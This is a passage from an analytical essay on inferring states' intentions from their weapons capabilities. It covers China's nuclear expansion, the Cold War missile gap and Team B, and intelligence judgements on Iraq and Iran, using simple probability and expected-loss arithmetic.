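| Silos that survive, on average | 0.8 | 12 |
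| Chance that none survives | 44% | about 1 in 200,000 |

A desperate government might gamble on a 44 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. Against 300 silos, that chance falls to almost zero, and the attacker should expect about a dozen missiles in return. The attack would also take 600 warheads, while the United States has only about 400 land-based missiles, which in recent years have carried one warhead each. More silos therefore help a state to retaliate, even if satellites can find every one of them.

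The calculation assumes warheads fail independently. Suppose the 80 per cent combines a 90 per cent chance that the missile works with an 89 per cent chance that a warhead it delivers destroys the silo. If both warheads travel on the same missile, a missile failure saves the silo, and the number of survivors out of 300 rises from 12 to 33. An attacker can use two different missiles for each silo, but it can't as easily guard against a design fault that all its missiles share.

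Empty silos are useful too. If 100 missiles are hidden among 320 silos, an attacker needs 640 warheads to destroy 96 of the missiles, compared with 200 if it knew which silos held them. If it can spare only 200 warheads, about 70 of the missiles survive.

### Why accuracy matters more than totals

The 80 per cent depends mostly on accuracy. Let *R* be the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo, and *C* the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. A standard approximation for the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is:

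*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)²)

If *R* is 300 metres and *C* is 200 metres, the chance of destroying the silo is 79 per cent. If the warheads are half as accurate (*C* is 400 metres), it falls to 32 per cent. Making up for that with a bigger explosion would take eight times the yield, because *R* grows only with the cube root of the yield. A state badly needs this much accuracy to destroy silos but has little use for it against cities.

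The number of warheads on each missile affects the incentive to strike first. An attacker with single-warhead missiles uses up two to destroy one of the enemy's, so it ends the exchange relatively worse off. If each missile carries three warheads, two missiles can destroy almost three. Such a force gives an advantage to whichever side fires first and is also a tempting target.

Disarming the United States would require far more warheads than China has. Firing two at each of the 400 loaded American silos would take 800, and about 16 silos would still survive. The United States has also kept about 50 silos empty but usable, and targeting those too would bring the total to 900. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated that China has about 620 warheads, of which its intercontinental missiles could deliver just over 400. Firing 400 of them, one at each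 loaded silo, would leave 80 silos intact.

Even a perfect attack on the silos would not destroy American submarines at sea. The US Navy has 14 missile submarines, which in recent years have carried roughly 90 warheads each. If eight were on patrol, about 720 warheads would survive, more than China's entire arsenal. The Americans would also have about half an hour's warning, long enough to launch the missiles in the silos before the attack arrived.

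China's inability to track American submarines is strong evidence against a plan to disarm the United States. Whatever Chinese leaders want, they cannot expect to succeed in doing so this year, and the 1,000 warheads that the Pentagon projects for 2030 would not change that unless China also found a way to track the submarines.

The DF-41 is the Chinese missile most suited to counterforce. *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that Chinese media credit it with landing within about 100 metres of its target. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 28 DF-41 launchers and that each missile can carry up to three warheads, or 84 in total. The new desert silos appear to be for the DF-31, which probably carries one warhead. If China filled all 320 desert silos with three-warhead DF-41s, it would have 960 accurate warheads there, enough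 to aim two at every loaded American silo. That would be much more worrying than a rise in the total number of warheads, although extra warheads would also help a few surviving missiles get past American defences.

### How fast China's arsenal is growing

Most public figures come from the Pentagon or from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the research group where Kristensen and Korda work.

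| Source and date | Chinese warheads |
|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2020 | Low 200s |
| Pentagon, 2022 | More than 400 |
| Pentagon, 2023 | More than 500 |
| Pentagon, 2024 | More than 600 |
| Pentagon, December 2025 | Low 600s through 2024 |
| Kristensen and colleagues, July 2026 | About 620 |
| Pentagon projection for 2030 | More than 1,000 |

China does not publish the size of its nuclear arsenal, and estimates for earlier years are disputed. *China’s Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts it at about 290 warheads in 2019. The arsenal has more than doubled since then, whichever early estimate is used, but it is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 warheads each. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which China has about 5 per cent.

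The growth of China's warhead stockpile has recently slowed. Korda (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon's latest report acknowledged the slowdown, but the Pentagon kept its projection for 2030. The FAS estimate rose by only about 20 warheads between March 2025 and July 2026. China could still get from 620 to 1,000 by mid-2030, but it would have to add about 95 a year, returning to roughly its average pace between 2020 and 2024.

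These two sets of estimates are less independent than they look. To reproduce the Pentagon's figure from the missiles they could see, Kristensen and colleagues had to assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They also warned that governments and outside researchers can end up citing each other.

American projections of China's arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the Pentagon's later figure. More recent projections have been too low. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) criticises the Pentagon for undercounting and quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". That criticism is fair for the forecasts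 made around 2020, but not for the older ones.

China has built 320 of the new silos in three desert fields, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin, and is adding 30 in the mountains further south-east for an older liquid-fuelled missile. In December 2025 the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the desert silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading, though they could have missed it. *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, an article by defence-industry.eu, reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted "hundreds" of loaded missiles by January 2026. But Kristensen and Korda, who wrote SIPRI's chapter on nuclear forces, put the figure at just over 100 in July. The Pentagon also says China has 550 launchers for intercontinental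 missiles but only 400 missiles, so many silos are probably empty.

Some of China's missile silos may not have worked. American intelligence found that corruption had left silos with lids that would not open properly, and in spring 2024 satellites photographed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs. An estimate of what China could launch in 2023 based on the number of silos would therefore have been too high.

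### A safer second strike

The simplest explanation for the build-up is that China's old arsenal was too easy to destroy. Henrik Hiim, a Norwegian specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, is one of its main proponents. Zhang agrees, drawing on Chinese sources that Western researchers rarely use.

China's old force was vulnerable. Cunningham cites a RAND estimate that 10 to 27 Chinese warheads would have survived an American first strike in 2017 if China had kept its forces at low alert. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang calculated that in 2010 China had a 38 per cent chance of successfully retaliating against the continental United States from its everyday alert level, and 90 per cent from full alert.

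Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. Zhang argues that China sized its force against whichever country its leaders considered the main enemy. In the 1980s this was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could hit Soviet cities. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as the main enemy, and leaders decided the size of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. A state that stops building when it has enough to retaliate is probably not seeking superiority, so this history is good evidence about the earlier leaders' aims. It is weaker evidence about Xi's, because he may have a different view of how many weapons are enough.

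Missile defence makes a small force even more vulnerable. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, built mainly to defend against North Korea. If each had a 50 per cent chance of a hit, the defenders could fire four at each of 11 warheads. Against 12 Chinese warheads that had survived a first strike, this would let fewer than two through on average. If China fired 300, the same firing pattern would stop only about ten. Limited defences are therefore of little use against a full attack but could be very useful against the few warheads left after a first strike, which is why Chinese planners find them threatening.

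In January 2025 Trump ordered a far larger missile shield, meant to stop attacks by major powers as well. The order gives China a reason to keep filling its silos, though it came too late to have caused China to start digging them in 2020. Zhang expects the final size of the Chinese force to depend heavily on what defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds.

The silos' location also fits this explanation. Kristensen and colleagues note that the three fields lie deeper inside China than nearly all its other intercontinental missile bases, and beyond the reach of America's conventional cruise missiles. Other purchases fit less well. China had spent almost three decades moving away from silos towards missiles on trucks, which are harder to find. It is also still installing liquid-fuelled missiles, and it still flies bombers that American air defences could easily detect.

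### Early warning and the no-first-use pledge

Missiles in silos are much less vulnerable if their owner fires them before the attack lands, which is called launch on warning. If an attacker thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that China would manage to launch all the missiles in 300 silos this way, the expected number that China could fire rises from 12 to about 41.

China seems to be acquiring the equipment to launch its missiles before an incoming strike lands. Korda reports that, according to the Pentagon, China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars would then confirm the attack. Chinese leaders might have about 20 minutes to decide, or less if the missiles came from a nearby submarine. Units have also practised launching under attack. Kristensen and colleagues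 describe a November 2021 exercise in which umpires told a missile battalion that an incoming strike would kill it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation.

*Launch on warning* (Gorgoń 2026) argues that sensors and the chain of command reveal more about Chinese doctrine than warhead numbers do. This is probably right, because a state that expected to fire first would have less need to spend money on detecting an attack. But early warning has other uses, such as guiding missile defences, and missiles kept constantly ready to retaliate could also be used to strike first.

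An early-warning system also takes years to build, so China could be building one without having decided to rely on it. In 2023 Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan found Chinese experts debating launch on warning but no clear decision to adopt it. The danger of the policy is that a false alarm could trigger a launch. In 1983 a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer had to judge for himself that the alarm was false.

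China says none of this changes its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China repeated the pledge and said it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security", but it has never said how large that minimum is. Chinese officials have said in private that China might respond with nuclear weapons if someone attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule.

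How China stores its warheads is better evidence of their purpose than what it says about them. Kristensen and colleagues believe that it keeps nearly all of them apart from the missiles, many in a central depot in the Qinling mountains. That protects against accidents and disloyal officers but would be a serious handicap in a surprise attack. Moving warheads to the missiles is therefore the nuclear equivalent of mobilisation, and a large, unexplained movement would be far more alarming than another hundred silos. Such a movement may become harder to see, because China has been tunnelling beside the Yumen silos since early 2025, and if it stores warheads there, they would have only a short way to travel.

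### Status and political leverage

Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert who works in Washington, thinks military threats cannot explain a build-up this large and fast. His *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) argues that Xi wants a bigger arsenal mainly for its political effect, to make Washington accept China as an equal and tolerate its political system. He attributes the build-up to both insecurity and ambition.

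He gives four reasons:

- American forces improved gradually, while China's response was sudden. China did not rush to expand after President Reagan announced a space-based missile shield in 1983, or after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.
- Silos are not the cheapest answer to missile defence. Russia, which has the same worry, developed unusual new weapons that could fly around the defences.
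- Senior Chinese experts were saying shortly before the silos came to light that the existing deterrent was largely credible, and many still don't understand the military case for the build-up.
- When foreign researchers found the silos in 2021, the government said nothing and state media dismissed them as windmills. If American weapons had forced China to build them, it had every reason to say so.

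Zhang's history answers the first point fairly well. In 1983 the United States was a quasi-ally of China, so China had little reason to build against it. The second point is right about missile defence, but missiles must also survive a first strike, and Zhao himself accepts that silos are a good way to do that. The experts' surprise shows that someone above them made the decision, but not why.

China's silence about its silos is the hardest of the four to explain away. A government that wanted to hide which silos were loaded might say little about them, but it would hardly need to pretend they were windmills. A government seeking status, however, had reason to show them off. China's parade of new intercontinental missiles in September 2025 fits the political explanation better than its earlier denials did.

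Chinese leaders have cared about status. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without the bomb China would not have had its international standing, and in 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's position as a great power. But leaders made similar statements through decades when the arsenal hardly grew, so these statements cannot explain why it grew when it did. Zhao argues more convincingly that Xi removed his predecessors' limits on the armed forces after coming to expect a long confrontation with Washington. If so, fear of the United States is also part of the political explanation. In a later paper, *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) attributes much of the nuclear rivalry to widening gaps in perception and less to deliberate design.

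### Cover for a war over Taiwan

The remaining explanation bears most directly on whether China plans to attack. Some American analysts, including Abraham Denmark, Caitlin Talmadge and Andrew Erickson, think China may want a nuclear shield behind which it could fight a conventional war. If Washington knew that any nuclear exchange would destroy American cities, its own nuclear threats would be much weaker. China could then invade Taiwan with less fear of American escalation, and might even deter the Americans from fighting at all. Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine, which were meant to keep NATO troops out, have strengthened worries that China might do this.

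The silo programme seems to predate the 2027 modernisation goal. Construction of the silo fields began in March 2020, a few months after the goal was set in late 2019, but a programme of that size would have needed years of design work. Zhang dates the main decision to 2015–16.

Cunningham raises a stronger objection to the shield argument, which assumes that the people who plan China's conventional wars also shape its nuclear forces. Until at least 2019, China made the two sets of decisions separately. She found little evidence that this had changed when the armed forces adopted new operational regulations in 2020. Exercises that combined a landing on Taiwan with nuclear alerts would be good evidence that China now makes these decisions together.

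Missiles alone cannot show whether China plans to invade, since a shield for an invasion and a shield against American attack need the same weapons. Suppose the probability that China would build the silos is 0.9 if it plans to invade and 0.7 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, which raises a 5 per cent estimate of a planned invasion to a little over 6 per cent. The arsenal could still make an invasion more likely later, because once leaders have a shield, whatever they built it for, they can expect a conventional war to do them less harm.

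### Matching explanations to evidence

In *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development* (2023), David Logan and Phillip Saunders compared six models of what China might want. They first worked out what forces each model should produce, and what else an observer should see in areas such as doctrine, infrastructure, policymaking and reactions to American policy. Then they checked these predictions against the evidence.

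| Model | What China wants | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Secure second strike | To retaliate after any attack | Strong |
| Nuclear shield | Also to deter limited nuclear strikes and American intervention, especially over Taiwan | Strong |
| Great-power status | Forces more like those of the United States and Russia | Strong |
| Bureaucratic politics | Nothing in particular, because the force results from bargaining among officials | Weak |
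| Theatre deterrence | To be able to fight with nuclear weapons on a battlefield | Least |
| Nuclear superiority | To dominate other nuclear states | Least |

Like the analysis of competing hypotheses, this guards against favouring one explanation from the start. But three of the six explanations had strong support because they predict many of the same things. The same problem arose earlier in separating planning from hedging, and counting more silos won't solve it. China's refusal to discuss limits doesn't help distinguish them either. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen without a breakthrough, and AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) noted that China has little reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller. Logan and Saunders expected that reluctance whether China was worried about survival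 or about prestige.

The method works better on the models at the bottom of the table. To seek superiority, China would need many more warheads and would probably have to make new plutonium for them. Its existing stock would support about 1,000 warheads, according to Kristensen and colleagues. By some estimates, two new reactors could produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. China says the reactors are for electricity, and one was still being tested in early 2025. Zhang thinks fissile material limits China less than people assume, so new plutonium production may give less warning than it appears to.

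The case for theatre deterrence has become somewhat stronger since 2023. Logan and Saunders said that deploying low-yield weapons would mark a significant change in Chinese thinking, and the Pentagon now thinks China is probably developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons. China's DF-26 missile, which can reach American bases on Guam, would be suitable for delivering them. China had about 300 DF-26 launchers by 2025, up from 18 in 2018. But most probably carry conventional warheads, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the force has only about 100 nuclear warheads.

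In February 2026 an American official also accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. International monitors had recorded two small tremors near the Chinese test site on the day of the alleged test but could not determine their cause, and Norwegian seismologists said one might have been an earthquake. The accusation should change an observer's estimate very little.

Cunningham doubts that anyone outside China knows why it is expanding its nuclear force. She points out that nearly every improvement that makes retaliation more certain also makes a threat of first use more believable. In 2015, a limited Chinese nuclear strike would have been close to suicidal, because the United States could have destroyed most of China's remaining weapons. With a larger force, China could fire a few weapons and still keep enough to deter a disarming attack.

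She also thinks American weapons only partly explain the change. Chinese experts had grown more worried about them, but too gradually to account for such a shift. It is still unclear why China waited decades to fix an obvious weakness, or why it returned to silos. She advised Washington not to assume the worst, because an American build-up could push China into steps it has not yet decided to take, an example of the security dilemma.

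China's desire for a safer second strike is the best-supported explanation, mainly because it accounts for the number and position of the silos. It probably does not account for the speed of the buildup, for which Zhao's emphasis on Xi is more convincing. There is little sign so far that China is preparing to start a nuclear war, and it lacks the forces to win one.

### The missile gap

Later evidence shows how well American analysts answered the same questions about the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and put Sputnik into orbit that October. In 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union was capable of having 100 such missiles about a year after the first entered service, and 500 within two or three years.

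That was an estimate of what Soviet factories could build, but many politicians and journalists took it as a forecast of what they would build. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages, because he had few missiles and wanted the Americans to think he had many.

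The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and by September 1961 satellite photographs had led the intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The real number of operational launchers was probably four. The first Soviet missile needed a huge launch site and many hours of preparation, so Khrushchev had decided to wait for a better one. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

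The estimate of industrial capability may have been reasonable, but it was a mistake to assume that a hostile state builds as much as it can. Anyone who projects the number of Chinese warheads from the number of silos, or from a few years of rapid growth, risks repeating that mistake.

American analysts then erred in the opposite direction, repeatedly underestimating during the 1960s how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. By the early 1970s the Soviets had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared past forecasts with the actual numbers, and his article strengthened the case of critics who thought the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet aims.

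### Team B

In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush agreed to let panels of outside experts examine the same secret intelligence as his analysts and write competing estimates. The best-known panel, now usually called Team B, assessed Soviet aims. Its chairman, the Harvard historian of Russia Richard Pipes, had chosen members who already took a pessimistic view of the Soviet Union.

Team B complained that the CIA concentrated on counting weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Team B looked instead at Soviet military writings, civil defence and the new heavy missiles with several warheads each. It concluded from this evidence that Soviet leaders did not accept that both sides would lose a nuclear war, and that they were seeking superiority and forces that could fight and win one.

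The panel was right that American analysts had sometimes assumed Moscow shared their belief in mutual vulnerability, and Soviet officers did write about winning a nuclear war. But such writings are contingency plans, and a Soviet Union that feared an American attack would have published much the same doctrine and built the same shelters.

Team B also explained away evidence that did not fit its view. It saw no sign that the Soviet Union had found a way to detect submarines without using sound, but it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such a system in secret and did not lower its estimate. If both finding a weapon and failing to find it count as evidence of the same aim, no observation can count against that aim. The panel's forecasts were also inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than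 half that.

After the Cold War, John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers for the Pentagon. *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), their study, found that the Americans had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far the Soviet leadership was deterred. Soviet planners had considered striking first if they were sure that an American attack was coming. But in a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev was briefed on what an American strike would do to the country, then asked to press a button that would launch three missiles with dummy warheads. According to one general who was involved, Brezhnev trembled and repeatedly asked his defence minister whether it was only an exercise.

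Former officials have reasons to remember themselves as peaceful, so documents are a useful check. Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist on nuclear forces, studied papers that a Soviet official had kept on the missile programme. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), he showed that Soviet missiles of the 1970s were much less accurate than American intelligence had believed, and that a good deal of the money went into making silos harder to destroy. The Soviet Union could not have carried out the disarming strike that Team B's supporters feared. In the earlier formula, if 1,000 silos are attacked with two warheads each, raising the miss distance from 200 to 400 metres increases the number that survive from about 44 to about 460.

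Hines and colleagues also found that Soviet arms factories were powerful enough to deliver more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, including some they did not want. So part of the build-up that Team B read as a bid for victory came from industry pursuing its own interests. Outsiders could see very little of this until the Soviet Union collapsed. Logan and Saunders found only weak support for a similar explanation in China, but open sources would be likely to miss bargaining inside a secretive government.

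## Acting against a capability before any decision to use it: Iraq and Iran

A government worried about a rival's weapons has to estimate how likely the rival is to use them and decide whether to act first. It may reasonably act even if it thinks an attack is unlikely, because removing a small chance of a very large loss can justify large sacrifices. In 2002 American intelligence agencies thought Saddam Hussein was unlikely to start a war with the United States, and in early 2025 they thought Iran's leader had not decided to build a nuclear bomb. American forces attacked both countries despite these assessments.

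### When acting pays

Let *p* be the chance of an attack, *C* the cost of acting against it and *L* the loss that acting would prevent. If acting always works, it pays when:

*p* > *C* / *L*

If acting means a loss of 20 and being attacked means a loss of 200, the threshold for acting is a 10 per cent chance of attack. A government that puts the chance at 15 per cent should therefore act, because doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.15 × 200 = 30, which is more than 20. Outsiders who see it act cannot conclude that it thought an attack was likely.

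According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Dick Cheney, by then vice president, applied an extreme version of this rule after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. At those odds, the rule justifies a response only if the weapon would do at least 100 times as much harm as the response.

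The rule leaves out the possibility that acting will fail or give the rival a new reason to attack. If these risks are included, acting is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than *C*/*L*.

| Assumption | Acting pays if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|
| Acting always works | 10% |
| Acting works half the time | 20% |
| Acting works half the time, and after a failure a rival that had no plan has a 10% chance of forming one | 27% |

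Under the assumptions in the last row, a government that initially puts the chance of attack at 5 per cent would raise it to about 7 per cent by acting. Acting makes an attack more likely whenever the initial estimate is below about 9 per cent, so in those cases it would be a mistake even if it had no other drawbacks.

The government could also wait for better evidence. Suppose it puts the chance of attack at 15 per cent. If it saw clear preparations in time, it could still act later with the same loss of 20 as acting now. With an even chance of seeing them, waiting has an expected loss of 0.15 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 200) = 16.5, which is less than 20. Acting now is better only if the chance of timely warning is below about 37 per cent.

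A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from gaining or using a capability later. It launches a pre-emptive attack to strike first when an enemy is about to attack. The Bush administration blurred the two in its National Security Strategy of September 2002, which defended action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The distinction matters because a government facing a distant threat, unlike one about to be attacked, can usually still wait.

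### Nuclear latency

Most arguments for preventive war since 1945 have been about nuclear weapons. A state has nuclear latency if it could build a bomb fairly quickly but has not decided to do so. To have a usable nuclear weapon, a state needs a way to make fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), enough of it, a working weapon design and a means of delivery.

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that percentage, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Most of the work comes early, because the centrifuges remove most of the unwanted uranium at that stage. The shares of work below come from the standard formula for enrichment work, assuming the discarded uranium still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

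| Enrichment | Main use | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Power reactors | About two-thirds |
| 20% | Research reactors | About 90% |
| 60% | Very few civilian uses | About 97% |
| 90% | Weapons and some naval reactors | 100% |

A state can therefore do two-thirds of the work of making bomb material while producing ordinary reactor fuel. The later steps have fewer innocent explanations. Mining and oil companies use some of the same detonators that are used in bombs, but no civilian project needs to squeeze a ball of uranium metal with precisely timed explosives. Weapon design is therefore the most revealing step, but also the easiest to hide, because it needs only small laboratories and computers.

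Missiles are weaker evidence of intent, because most carry conventional warheads. A satellite launcher can also be a step towards a long-range missile. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* that Iran could use its launch technology to begin developing an intercontinental missile before 2035, if it tried.

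Vipin Narang, a political scientist who later worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon, gave an influential account of nuclear hedging in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). He distinguished states that want the option of a bomb from states that have decided to get one. Some hedgers only acquire civilian technology that would shorten the time needed to build a bomb. Others, such as Japan, keep the option in case an ally abandons them. The most advanced hedgers prepare for a weapon but stop short of building one, often because their leaders disagree, as Sweden's did in the 1950s and 1960s.

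States that have decided to get a bomb may race for it openly, rely on a great power to shield them, or hide the work. Narang classed Iraq in the 1980s as a hider. Counting centrifuges, like counting landing ships, does not show what a state has decided. An outsider cannot use the count alone to tell a hider from an advanced hedger, which is developing the ability to build a bomb but has not decided to build one.

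### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Analysts had good reasons to suspect Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a much larger nuclear weapons programme than American intelligence had known about, and in 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons. UN inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme.

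They were much less worried about what Saddam would do with these weapons. In a letter to the Senate that month, CIA director George Tenet released part of a closed hearing at which an intelligence official had called the likelihood of Saddam starting an attack in the foreseeable future "low". The official said the likelihood of him using chemical or biological weapons was "pretty high" if the United States attacked first, which implied that an invasion might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

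The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the team they sent to look for the weapons, published its main report in 2004. It found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and that its biological weapons programme was over by 1996. The team found some old chemical shells but no sign of renewed production.

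They also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once economic sanctions ended. His government had no written plan for this, and his subordinates knew his aim from their long acquaintance with him and his occasional remarks. Saddam therefore had a conditional intention, but he had no capability or contingency plan and had made no decision. The analysts had badly misjudged his capabilities, though they were roughly right about his aims.

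Analysts inferred Iraq's capability from Saddam's aims, the reverse of the usual error with a build-up. Saddam had wanted banned weapons, had built them before and had lied about them, so analysts assumed he still had them. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that this shared assumption had led them to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive. For example, Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought they were for conventional rockets, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed.

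A presidential commission reported in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It said analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons programmes, and had attributed the lack of evidence to successful concealment. Lord Butler's British review of 2004 suggested that analysts were overreacting to having underestimated Iraq before 1991.

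Butler was also surprised that nobody had reassessed the intelligence in early 2003, when more than 700 UN inspections were finding almost nothing. Suppose an analyst was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had banned weapons, and the inspections had a 60 per cent chance of finding them if they existed. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing should have lowered the estimate to about 78 per cent. If the chance of finding them was 90 per cent, the estimate should have fallen to about 47 per cent. An analyst who assumed that Iraq could hide anything would have stayed at 90 per cent however little the inspectors found.

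Saddam's behaviour made the mistake easier to make. The Iraq Survey Group thought he wanted Iran to believe that he might still have the weapons. In *The Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi records, put more weight on disorder, arguing that Iraqi leaders could not get frightened subordinates to cooperate fully with inspectors. She also argued that admitting to past cheating seemed likely to bring more punishment than relief. Either explanation gives a state without weapons reasons to be evasive, so Iraq's concealment was weaker evidence of weapons than it looked.

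Tony Blair, the British prime minister during the invasion, defended it to the official British inquiry in 2010 by saying that the attacks of 11 September had changed how much risk he was prepared to accept. This is an argument for a lower threshold, and it could in principle justify acting on uncertain intelligence. But governments cannot set a threshold without a realistic estimate of the cost. In late 2002 the White House budget director expected the war to cost $50 billion to $60 billion, and by 2014 Congress had provided about $800 billion. If acting costs 200 in the earlier example instead of 20, the threshold rises from 10 per cent to 100. In 2016 the inquiry found that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and that the invasion was not a last resort.

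### Iran before June 2025

Observers could measure most of Iran's capability. Western governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, say Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003. Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. In 2015 it agreed to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its limits a year later. In April 2021 it started enriching to 60 per cent, days after an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel.

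The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, 32.3 kilograms more than four weeks earlier. It also had about six tonnes enriched up to 5 per cent and more than 20,000 installed centrifuges. The uranium enriched up to 60 per cent contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the stock further. Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have enriched uranium to this level.

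In March 2025, by contrast, Gabbard told the US Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Iran International's *US sees Iran's advocates of nuclear arms emboldened* (2025) reported her saying that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003, and that US intelligence agencies were watching for any decision to do so. According to Jewish Insider, she added that a taboo in Iran on discussing the bomb in public was eroding, and that the country's stockpile was "unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons".

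Just Security reported that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had already decided to speed up both enrichment and weapons work. Israel published little of its evidence, so outsiders could not easily compare it with the American judgement. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, addressed only Iran's capability when he likened its programme to a puzzle: "They have the pieces, and one day they could eventually put them together."

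In June Trump and Gabbard seemed to disagree about whether Iran was close to a bomb, but she insisted that they were saying the same thing, as FactCheck.org recounted in *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*. They could both have been right, because a state can be close to a bomb without trying to build one. "Close" was itself ambiguous:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency thought that Iran could probably make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in less than a week.
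- Iranian engineers were looking for a way to turn the stockpile into a working weapon within months if their leaders decided to build one, according to American intelligence described by Israel Hayom (2025).
- CNN's sources thought that a weapon Iran could deliver to a target was up to three years away.

Iran did not need uranium enriched to 60 per cent for its power reactors, so the stockpile nearly rules out a purely civilian programme. But a government that only wanted the option of building a weapon would also want such a stockpile, as would one that wanted something to trade for sanctions relief. American assessments long held that Khamenei had chosen to stay at the threshold of a weapon while avoiding the consequences of building one, as ArcaMax reported. That was probably the best reading of the public evidence in early 2025, though it depended heavily on the choices of Khamenei,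 who was in his eighties.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and sites. The same day, Iran told the agency that it intended to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing first. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking three nuclear sites, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the bombing had extensively damaged the Natanz plants and probably done very significant damage to Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

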